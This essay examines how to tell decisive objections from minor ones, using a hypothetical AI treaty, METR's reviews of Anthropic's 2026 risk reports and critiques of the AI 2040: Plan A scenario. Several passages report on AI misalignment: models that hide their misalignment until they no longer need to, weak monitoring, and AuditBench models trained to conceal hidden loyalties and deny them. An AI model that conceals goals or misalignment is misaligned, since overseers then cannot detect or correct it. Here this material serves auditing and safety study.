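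The treaty assumes that superintelligence needs enormous data centres. An objection to this assumption is decisive because the treaty's inspections depend on it and a more efficient algorithm could make it false.

An objection can fail to be decisive because the assumption it attacks matters little, or because that assumption is very unlikely to be false. The treaty's drafters may have assumed that the inspectors' offices will be ready by March. That could easily be wrong, but then the inspectors would work from a hotel until May. The drafters also assume that data centres will keep needing electricity, which helps the inspectors find them. The treaty would be in serious trouble if that were false, but it's hard to think of an event in the next fourteen years that would make it so.

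For the assumption about data centres, a signpost might be the amount of computing needed to match a fixed model's performance, measured every year. As a shaping action, governments could steer research money away from making training cheaper. As a hedge, they could draft a second version of the treaty now, one that tracks chip sales rather than buildings. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must not be open to deliberate deception. That is difficult here, because a government that had found a more efficient method would have a strong reason to hide it.

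The procedure has a gap because it examines one plan at a time. The 2002 book states explicitly that a plan's likelihood of success doesn't drive the method. An objection might break one of the treaty's load-bearing assumptions and force a major revision, yet the treaty could still be the best plan available. So an objection that breaks a load-bearing assumption is worth comparing across plans, but it isn't necessarily decisive.

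Dewar and colleagues also concede that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and that following one plan over time can't prove it either unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They instead ask whether planners find the method useful, and the Army's doctrine and personnel planners evidently did. But planners may like a method because it makes meetings go well, so their approval is weak evidence that it finds the right assumptions.

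### Mechanisms and thresholds

"The treaty could be evaded" challenges an assumption the plan depends on, but the officials can't do much with it. They need to know how the evasion would happen (the *mechanism*) and how likely or large it would have to be before the treaty stopped being the better plan (the *threshold*).

Say the critic of the treaty answers that the rival would build its hidden data centre inside a military base and would need three years there to produce superintelligence. The officials think the treaty has a 40% chance of success if this doesn't happen and a 10% chance if it does. Writing *h* for the chance that it happens, the treaty's overall chance in percent is

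40 − 30*h*.

This falls to the law's 35% when *h* is one-sixth, or about 17%. If *h* is lower, the officials should keep the treaty, even though the critic has found a real weakness.

The officials can take the calculation further by supposing that the rival is certain to try and that the other side's satellites and informers have the same chance *p* of finding the site each year. The site then stays hidden for three years with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is more than one-sixth only if *p* is below about 45%. Whether the treaty "could be evaded" now depends partly on whether investigators would have at least a 45% chance of finding a hidden data centre each year. A government could get some evidence on this by having one team hide mock sites and another look for them. If the officials think there is only an even chance that the rival would try, the 45% threshold drops to about 31%.

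The Central Command red team warned that Afghan forces "might not be capable" but gave no threshold, so a planner could agree with the warning without changing the plan.

*Robust decision making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in 2003, does this kind of analysis with computers and many more variables. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than starting from a single best guess, and search for the combinations of conditions under which the plan does badly. They often measure this by *regret*, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved in it. One RAND study, in the collection *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, used the method to look for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies that would hold up across many futures.

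A very small version for the two AI plans varies only the chance of finding the hidden site, and assumes that the rival tries.

| Chance of finding the site each year | Treaty succeeds | Law succeeds | Regret if the government chose the treaty | Regret if it chose the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38.1% | 35% | 0 | 3.1 points |
| 45% | 35.0% | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 29.7% | 35% | 5.3 points | 0 |
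| 10% | 18.1% | 35% | 16.9 points | 0 |

Officials who don't know which row they are in might choose the law, because its largest regret is 3.1 points, compared with 16.9 for the treaty. That reasoning depends heavily on which rows the analyst included. If the officials could rule out the bottom two, the treaty would be at least as good as the law in every remaining row. The table is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people arguing about whether treaties work might find that they differ only on whether the chance is nearer 30% or 60%.

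If the government was going to choose the treaty and a critic proves that the chance is 30%, the objection is worth the 5.3 points of regret that the government avoids.

### Whether a small repair would do

Before giving up the treaty, the officials should check whether they can fix it. Perhaps they could add a clause that lets inspectors visit military bases at a day's notice. If this stops the hidden data centre but lowers the treaty's chance of success by one percentage point, because the rival is slightly less likely to sign, the repaired treaty has a 39% chance and is still better than the law.

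With the critic, the officials sign a treaty with a 39% chance of success instead of one with a 30% chance. The objection may seem minor, but by the formula it is worth nine percentage points, more than the five it was worth when the only remedy was to switch plans.

Whether such an objection is decisive depends on whether we count the repaired treaty as a new plan, but the label matters little. A red team shouldn't look only for objections that would force a plan to be abandoned. In Klein's example, the developers already had a fix for the algorithm that was too slow for soldiers' laptops, and mentioning the problem was probably more useful than most grand objections to the project.

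An objection is decisive against the plan as a whole if no small change can meet it. For example, if neither government would ever admit foreign inspectors to its bases, the extra clause is useless and the officials must again choose between 30% and 35%. The objection that the treaty doesn't say who replaces an inspector who falls ill is not decisive, because adding one sentence would fix it.

Owners tend to think that their plans need only small repairs, but even small repairs have drawbacks. Six clauses that each took off one percentage point would lower a 40% treaty to 34%, below the law, even though each clause looked minor when somebody proposed it. Repairs also add assumptions. For example, a right to inspect military bases at a day's notice assumes that nobody can empty a building overnight.

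### Attacking the conclusion or the argument

The objections so far are direct reasons to doubt that a plan will work. A critic can also challenge the reasons for thinking that it will. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of objection a *rebutting* defeater and the second an *undercutting* defeater. Suppose someone sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. If the person who painted it says it's white, that is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe the wall isn't red. If they learn that a red lamp is lighting the room, that is an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

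The officials' 40% for the treaty might rest partly on a trial in which inspectors found all ten test sites that a partner government had hidden. A critic then discovers that the partner had told the inspectors where to look. The officials should go back to whatever they would have believed without the trial, because the discovery discredits the trial without showing that inspectors are bad at finding sites. If they would have said 30%, they should switch to the law, and the objection is worth five points. If they would have said 38% anyway because they had plenty of other evidence, the objection is worth nothing. The worth of an undercutting objection therefore depends on how much other support the conclusion has, which the critic may not know.

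Safety engineers use the same distinction. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a company may have to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a way of building these arguments around *defeaters*, or reasons for doubt. Engineers list every defeater they can think of and become more confident as they eliminate them. The method separates doubts about a claim, doubts about the evidence, and doubts about the step from the evidence to the claim. A bridge inspector, for example, might find, respectively, a crack, a faulty strain gauge, or a working gauge that nobody had read in winter.

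AI companies have begun to publish such arguments about their own models, and outside reviewers have begun to object to them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that part of the report in May. It agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

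Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. These objections undercut the step from the survey to the conclusion. METR also found a mistake in the evidence itself, because Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Finally, METR found a gap in the argument, since AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it, and that could be dangerous too.

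METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR's objections therefore greatly reduced how much the report proved but hardly changed the estimate of risk. They also led to repairs, and METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

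The pattern recurred in the autumn, with more at stake. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk that a model might act against its makers' intentions in a high-stakes setting. Its argument rests on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A third is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other forms of misalignment.

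In October, three METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

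This objection may not matter when deciding whether to keep using the July models, since the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but it could matter a great deal when deciding about the next models. If the conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capability, it is very vulnerable, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. Anthropic lists related worries among the limitations of its argument, such as the possibility that capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of what was useful in the review.

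Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during its check.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had much more access, including to a large amount of non-public data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic used as an early warning. The dispute is about that threshold, which serves as a signpost. If an outside reviewer with good access can't tell whether the models have passed it, the signpost isn't as clear as Dewar and colleagues would want, and the company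 could pass it without changing course.

### Decisive and false

None of these tests shows whether an objection is true. The critic of the treaty could name a mechanism, give a threshold, challenge an assumption the treaty depends on, and raise a problem that doesn't apply to the licensing law, yet still be wrong about what the rival would do. If the officials believe the critic and switch, they will have traded a 40% chance for a 35% one. Accepting a false objection does harm only when the objection is decisive, because one that doesn't change the choice doesn't change the result.

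A critic who knows the tests can also write to them. It takes an evening to invent a mechanism and a plausible number. (This is a particular danger for prizes that pay critics for changing someone's mind.)

The tests are more useful for deciding what to check. Suppose the officials think there's a 40% chance that the critic is right about the hidden data centre. The treaty's chance is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 36%, so they should keep it for now. But if they could find out for certain, there's a 40% chance they would learn that they should switch, which would gain them five points. Finding out is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points on average, which the officials can compare with the cost of an investigation. If an objection wouldn't change their choice even if it were true, checking it is worth nothing unless the answer would help somebody repair the plan or design a better one.

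An owner can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a true objection because it is familiar. Yudkowsky describes telling someone about people who use their intelligence to argue away whatever they dislike. The next time the two disagreed, the man accused him of being one of those people, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said. The man was using the label as a general counterargument. An owner can misuse "that's a fully general counterargument" and "we've heard that one before" in the same way, to dismiss an objection without finding a flaw in it.

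A familiar objection shouldn't change an estimate that already allows for it. If officials have heard many times that new leaders abandon their predecessors' policies, and took that into account when they arrived at 40%, they needn't lower the figure when they hear it again. But they may have agreed with the objection every time without ever adjusting their estimate for it. They can find out by checking how they got the 40%.

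They should also check that a stock objection applies equally to every plan. Suppose nobody had allowed for fickle leaders, and each country's next leader has an 80% chance of keeping a policy going. The licensing law needs one leader to keep it going, so its chance falls from 35% to 35% × 0.8 = 28%. The treaty needs a leader in each of the two countries to do so. If the leaders' choices are independent, its chance falls from 40% to 40% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 25.6%, which makes the law the better plan. The officials missed this because they first guessed that the objection took ten points from both plans.

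## The objections to one published plan, AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. People raised so many objections that a list of the ten most common left out a large share of them. Some people objected to the treaty, and others to the economics, the politics or the idea of writing such a plan at all.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other to superintelligence. Companies declare their large data centres, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while engineers install devices that can check what the chips are doing. Research resumes in 2030, but AI companies have to publish nearly all of it, which lets dozens of firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds some in Mongolia, where neither country could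 defend its own centres if the deal collapsed. In 2035 AI matches the best human experts, and governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 they let companies move on to superintelligence. AI 2040: Plan A estimates that it would arrive around 2030 without the deal.

*AI 2040: Plan A* calls its proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of" and compares it with four others. Under Plan B, America sabotages China's AI programme and spends the time it gains on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American company gives up part of its lead, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, and Plan S is an indefinite halt. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated the chance that each plan would lead to a "great future" if America tried it from early 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives his median figures as 42%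 for Plan A, 25% for both B and C+, 20% for C and 10% for D, with none for S. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. He and four colleagues put the chance that Plan A happens at only 3% to 15%, and all five think Plan D is the most likely.

### Testing a plan by writing out its success

Plan A uses *scenario scrutiny* to test its own policy. This method is the reverse of a premortem because it starts from success. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that someone with a policy tries to write a plausible course of events in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government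 in the story keeps an agreement that it would gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why or change the plan.

AI 2040: Plan A gives examples of flaws that writing a plan out as a story can expose. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may find, on trying to write the story, that they favor democracy but have no specific proposal. A plan to retrain workers, as governments did after earlier waves of automation, may rest on a bad analogy, because general AI could do the new jobs too. People who want to "beat China" may not have thought about what follows, and the essayist Gwern asks what America would do with a one-year lead. Other plans miss the main problem. Suppose a company suspects that its most powerful AI is misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making AI companies liable for harm doesn't settle whether the company should stop,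 or help it if stopping means losing the race.

The method also exposed a flaw in the draft of Plan A. The draft called for the two governments to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. But a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, and much of it didn't exist. Its authors added a crash programme earlier in the story, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", and changed their real policy priorities to match. Finding this flaw required no forecasting, because two parts of the plan contradicted each other.

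Plan A is written as a story, and its writers concede that this has several drawbacks. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. Its writers may become more confident while remaining confused about whatever they skipped, and they may fix on one future when they should prepare for many. A story also doesn't show which of its details the plan depends on. For example, critics devoted a lot of effort to one of Plan A's four principles, publishing nearly all AI research. One of the authors later told a reader, in the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that it is "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan and that weaker transparency rules would do.

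In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy ...". In the story, a new president proposes the deal and China accepts. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives reasons why both might agree, but it describes the plan's adoption as a recommendation and only its later effects as predictions. The stress test is therefore much better at showing what might follow a deal than whether there would be one.

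Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, adds that designing a scenario that favours a particular outcome isn't very hard. The authors reply that designing a coherent one is very hard, because ideas they liked kept conflicting with other parts of the story. Both can be right, since checking for consistency eliminated the draft that lacked verification technology, but a consistent story can still depend on something that will never happen. The authors accept that passing their test isn't enough. They compare the scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with a bid, which a client can reasonably demand without promising the firm the contract.

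### What the critics objected to

The AI Futures Project paid one of its critics, Richard Ngo, to work part-time for about a year, mostly criticising drafts. It then asked him to publish his remaining objections at the launch, without reviewing them first.

Ngo's first objection is that Plan A is an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation, so readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, the plan has a handover to AIs in 2040, and Ngo would prefer a far slower one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), says the authors would too. This rather supports Ngo's complaint, since they put the date in the title. Mowshowitz replies that any story has to choose one path and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates.

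Ngo also thinks the plan is too concerned with a race against China. He expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious anyway, and he worries that talk of a race could help start one. He thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation. Mowshowitz also dislikes the race framing, but thinks people in Washington would dismiss a plan that ignored it.

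Finally, Ngo argues that the authors expect AI's abilities to take off too sharply. AI's effects on the world have lagged behind its measured abilities, and he thinks anyone predicting a sudden jump should explain why that gap will close. The authors answer that they have a good forecasting record and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than they predicted in *AI 2027*, their previous scenario.

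Another critic asked whether Plan A is really a deal. Plan A describes in detail how each side could cripple the other's computing power, but says little about how governments would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the scenario, countries ban a training method when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. A government might not want to make its economy vulnerable to a rival on those terms. Nuclear deterrence has a clear warning signal because radar can detect missiles, whereas the warning about a dangerous AI project might come from a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The authors reply that they debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and think that even a loose arrangement is better than none.

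The same critic doubts that China would think it needed the deal, because China leads in batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies and may not expect to lose in AI. The authors partly agree. They say that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, but America would have more.

Krier published nine objections. His most developed one is that monitoring devices on data-centre networks, and the power to shut down most training, would give governments tools for repression. He points out that states have committed more of history's horrors than companies have. He also thinks the plan is naive about Beijing, that growth of 50% in 2032 is implausible, and that societies cope with new technology better by trial and error than by following a plan.

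*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accuses Krier of misrepresenting the plan, and some of the accusations are fair. He quoted the authors' remark that the world has no central planner for AI as if they regretted it, but they had named it as a constraint on any plan. The authors also list as a "false representation" his view that the plan leaves too little room for trial and error, which is really a disagreement about the plan's effects. They think that ten extra years create more room, while he thinks that caps and compulsory publication settle too much at the start. When a reader asked which quotations were misrepresentations and which were disagreements, an author answered that all were misleading to varying degrees and declined to go through them.

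The authors did concede that their proposed tax on AI persuasion needs a better design. In their reply, they had asked how Plan A would give the American government any power it lacks now. But in the discussion underneath, one author agreed that the plan involves governments in AI more than at present, and wrote that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects that involvement to go badly.

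Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticizes the plan from the other side. He calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects that people working with AIs on alignment would converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He hopes Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to make leaders switch to Plan S.

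Mowshowitz collected the most common objections and answered each in a line or two. He paraphrased the objections and warned that the people who hold them might not recognise their own views.

| Objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|
| America would never do it | "Not with that attitude"; if it's true, find an alternative |
| China would never do it | The same |
| The plan ignores the race, or makes too much of it | The emphasis is about right |
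| It is too fast, or too slow | Slower would be better if it were achievable |
| Markets will handle alignment | Then you should oppose the plan, but you're wrong |
| Controls on computing power are authoritarian | Big problems have real costs, and the plan tries to limit these |
| It wouldn't work, and only a full pause would | A strong objection that deserves debate |
| The economic forecasts are too optimistic | They are, but the plan survives slower growth |
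| It mixes prediction with aspiration | Scenarios always do |
| It needs unlikely things to happen | So does every real future |

He takes it as a good sign that many of the complaints are symmetrical. This is a weak sign, because both sides would also criticize a plan that slowed AI enough to be expensive but not enough to be safe.

His last reply is also too quick. Every detailed story contains unlikely events, and most of them don't matter, but the more of them a plan needs, the less likely it is to succeed. Plan A needs China's consent, for example, but not Mongolia. If a plan needs ten things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, however normal it is for surprising things to happen.

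### Sorting five of the objections

Five of these objections, sorted by the tests for a decisive objection, look like this.

| Objection | Which alternatives avoid it | Assumption it attacks | What could help settle it by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is not coming soon | Only D | AI will soon automate AI research | Whether AI can run a whole research programme |
| America would never do it | C and D, and partly C+ | A president would restrain American companies and admit Chinese inspectors | The 2028 election, domestic laws, talks with Beijing |
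| Alignment work would reach wrong answers | Only S | Researchers helped by AIs can recognise a wrong answer | Trials on models with known flaws, which would settle only part of it |
| The deal has no way to settle disputes | B, C and D, and largely S | Governments can bargain over each dispute without a crisis | A draft procedure that both governments accept |
| It gives governments dangerous powers | Disputed | Officials will use monitoring only for its stated purpose | Tests of whether the devices expose private data |

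Much of the second column is a judgement. For example, Plan S also needs a treaty, but it "largely" avoids the objection about disputes because a flat ban leaves less to argue about than a rule that allows some kinds of research. Someone who expects constant quarrels over what counts as research would disagree.

The strongest and loudest objection, according to Mowshowitz, is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, and he says that anyone who believes this should oppose Plan A. The objection applies to every plan that makes sacrifices to slow AI down, so it matters a great deal to the choice between slowing and racing, and less to the choice among ways of slowing. By Lifland's figures, Plan A beats Plan D by 32 percentage points if superintelligence is on the way. Suppose that adopting Plan A needlessly would be as bad as losing eight percentage points (an invented figure). Plan A is then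 worth adopting if the chance that superintelligence is coming exceeds 8 ÷ (8 + 32), or 20%. The two sides therefore need to agree only on whether the chance is above some threshold, not on when superintelligence will arrive. They would still disagree about how much harm adopting Plan A needlessly would do, and Mowshowitz doesn't think it obvious that the harm would be small.

Events could largely settle this objection. AI 2040: Plan A includes a version of Plan D in which AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, expects faster progress. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. If companies still employ large teams of human researchers in 2031 because their AIs can't do the work, the paper's timeline will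 have been wrong. But a deal signed in 2029 would pause training, so the timeline could no longer be tested this way.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that the two sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%. If enough of them occurred, the sceptics would become much more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they think the triggers will never occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how often people have ignored supposed red lines.

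One of the plan's authors thinks that almost all of the dispute with Krier comes down to this objection. One reader replied that they fully expect superintelligence but still distrust the plan. Krier says his doubts are about whether AI must be a single entity with drives of its own, not about how capable it will become.

"America would never do it" is hardly an objection for a president choosing among the plans, because whether America does it is partly the president's decision. It matters more to an advocate with limited time. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.32 percentage points, while moving it from Plan D to C+ raises that chance by 0.15. Campaigning for domestic regulation is therefore the better use of an advocate's time only if the same effort would raise C+'s chances at least 2.1 times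 as much as Plan A's. The low odds given for Plan A don't settle this, because they are estimates of how likely the plan is, not of how much an advocate could change that likelihood.

The two causes may also support each other. In August the authors wrote that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and then expand it into an international agreement, and Kokotajlo now takes the same view. Ngo had recommended something similar, but the authors gave a different reason. They argue that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so slowing America also slows China.

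Kokotajlo has also revised his estimate of the plan's prospects, according to Lawfare's summary of a podcast with him. The interview by Rodriguez and Cox gives a 5% to 20% chance for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes than the plan itself.

Mowshowitz's best evidence against "never" is the pandemic response, which included months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in cash payments that had also looked impossible in January 2020. Arms control has a more mixed record. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one lapsed in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman cites Plan A's own estimate that its deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

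China might refuse the deal because its terms favor America. The scenario gives America 35% of the world's computing power and robots, and China 20%. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz thinks China might accept equality but would reject any deal that made American superiority permanent. If so, Mowshowitz says, there may be no terms that both countries would sign. Diplomats could begin to test this objection by asking Chinese officials.

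One reason governments give for refusing is that nobody could check compliance, which engineers can test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system the company is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. A working pilot would remove that excuse, but governments that could check a deal might still not want one, as Friedman's title suggests.

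Soares's objection is the most likely of the five to change which plan someone chooses if they already believe that superintelligence is close. If researchers can't recognise a wrong answer about alignment, then Plans A, B, C and D all end badly, and only S avoids the problem. The plan's authors have written that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A", but they prefer A, mainly because they expect a total halt to break down within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done. So the choice between A and S depends on how hard alignment is and how long a deal would last.

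Kokotajlo doesn't answer Soares's objection in his case for Plan A. He thinks a decade could be enough if researchers first build human-level AIs that are "in fact aligned" and then use them to solve the rest. Soares worries that people would believe they had built such AIs when they hadn't. Kokotajlo accepts that they could make this mistake, because a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, and he says researchers don't have a reliable, fast feedback process for finding such errors. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

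People who doubt both the alignment work and the durability of a halt have another option. One reader proposed keeping most of Plan A but heavily restricting the supply of chips, rather than trying to stop algorithms from improving, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone who replied counted this among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

People disagree about whether the objection about government power favours the alternatives. The critic who asked whether Plan A is a deal points to its limits on private use. Computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could serve customers with a firm guarantee that nobody keeps their data, while a million times as much could run without that guarantee. The authors reply that surveillance would be worse under B, C or D, where fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would see less of what they did.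 They also say that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on new downloadable models. Those changes would be easy to make and would address a good part of the objection.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers some fears about home computers by citing the plan's estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, which nobody could do in secret. Governments could therefore leave these devices unregulated, at least until the world makes many more of them or somebody finds a way to train with much less computing power.

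### Criticising a strategy that nobody has written down

Plan A's critics could quote it, though they sometimes did so badly. People who want to criticise an AI company's overall strategy often have to work out what it is first. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an essay from 2025, begins by listing five beliefs that seem to lie behind Anthropic's choices, including that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard and that totalitarian regimes or rogue actors are reasonably likely to misuse AI. It then sets out the strategy that seems to follow, starting with staying at the frontier to keep "a seat at the table".

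If a critic is 80% sure of each of five such guesses, and the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. When a guess is wrong, the company can reply that it never believed that, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the reply is a correction or an evasion. They also can't check whether the company's beliefs are consistent with one another, which is the kind of check that revealed the gap in the draft of Plan A.

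There are reasons to leave a strategy unwritten. Krier prefers government strategies that keep options open, and some people who know Anthropic well doubt that thinking carefully about exactly what must happen is a good way to direct research. But an unwritten strategy is hard to compare fairly with a written one. A plan that doesn't say where its data centres will go can't be mocked for putting them in Mongolia, so the more detailed plan will usually draw more objections, whether or not it is worse. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander presents the plan as a floor against which people can judge whatever politicians propose, a comparison that requires politicians to propose something.

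Anthropic has written down its reasoning on narrower questions, as in its August risk report, which gave METR's reviewers stated claims to dispute.

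## Testing critics on problems with known answers

The people arguing over Plan A won't learn who was right for years, if ever. Someone who wants to hire one of them as a critic can test sooner how well they spot errors, by giving them all a document with *planted flaws*, errors that an examiner inserted on purpose. Each planted flaw a critic finds is a hit, and the *hit rate* is the share of planted flaws found. An objection to something that isn't wrong is a false alarm. Precision, as for judges of attacks on a model, is the share of the critic's objections that are right.

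### Nine errors in a medical paper

Medical editors have used this method on their own reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised the origins of three published clinical trial reports and put nine major and five minor errors into each. More than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned them to a day-long workshop, a training package to study at home, or no training.

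Before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper, according to *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008). The error they found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who wanted to reject a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

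The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

| Average major errors found, out of nine | Home study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

The researchers concluded that the benefit of training was no longer apparent by the third paper, because the remaining gap wasn't statistically significant after they adjusted for earlier performance and for the number of comparisons. But the trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, so they don't seem to have forgotten anything, and the untrained group partly caught up. It's hard to say why, because the papers may have differed in difficulty and weaker reviewers were more likely to drop out.

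Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, reports that reviewers found 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures come from a single trial, apparently this one, so they aren't independent evidence. The review adds a 95% confidence interval for the difference, from 0.20 to 0.90 errors. Training therefore probably helped a little, but the trained reviewers still missed well over half of the errors.

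The trial also shows that an answer key helps people score reviews consistently. Two people who counted the planted errors each review had caught agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two editors who rated the reviews' overall quality agreed less (0.65).

A low hit rate can understate a critic's skill, though. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. A strategy critic who has found a decisive objection might sensibly do the same, so anyone measuring hit rates should ask critics for every flaw they can find.

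### Planting errors for AI reviewers

Recent studies have mostly used the method to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. (The *BMJ* reviewers had different papers with different errors, so these figures don't show that AI reviewers are better than people.)

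Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them. To make the test harder, Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they used, and no system raised the possibility of unreported measures. This is a worrying weakness in a strategy critic, because plans often fail because of what they leave out. One of the better objections to Plan A was that it includes little about how governments would settle disputes.

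In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors that were closer to decisive objections. They had AI models rewrite passages of machine learning papers so that a key claim no longer held, which produced 713 paper-error pairs. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, identified the planted error 39.1% of the time with ten guesses and 19.2% of the time with three.

False alarms are harder to count than hits. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and caught 71 errors. The other comments may include both false alarms and correct complaints about the original papers, which nobody had checked for flaws. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best system also caught about 72%. They then put their reviewing tool online and let users vote on its comments. About 59% of the votes were positive,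 and most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

### Flaws hidden in a model

Researchers can also plant flaws in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an audit game in which teams searched a model for a hidden goal. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and passed if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

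It passed 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool uses another AI model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, because the continuations may contain information that doesn't come out in conversation.

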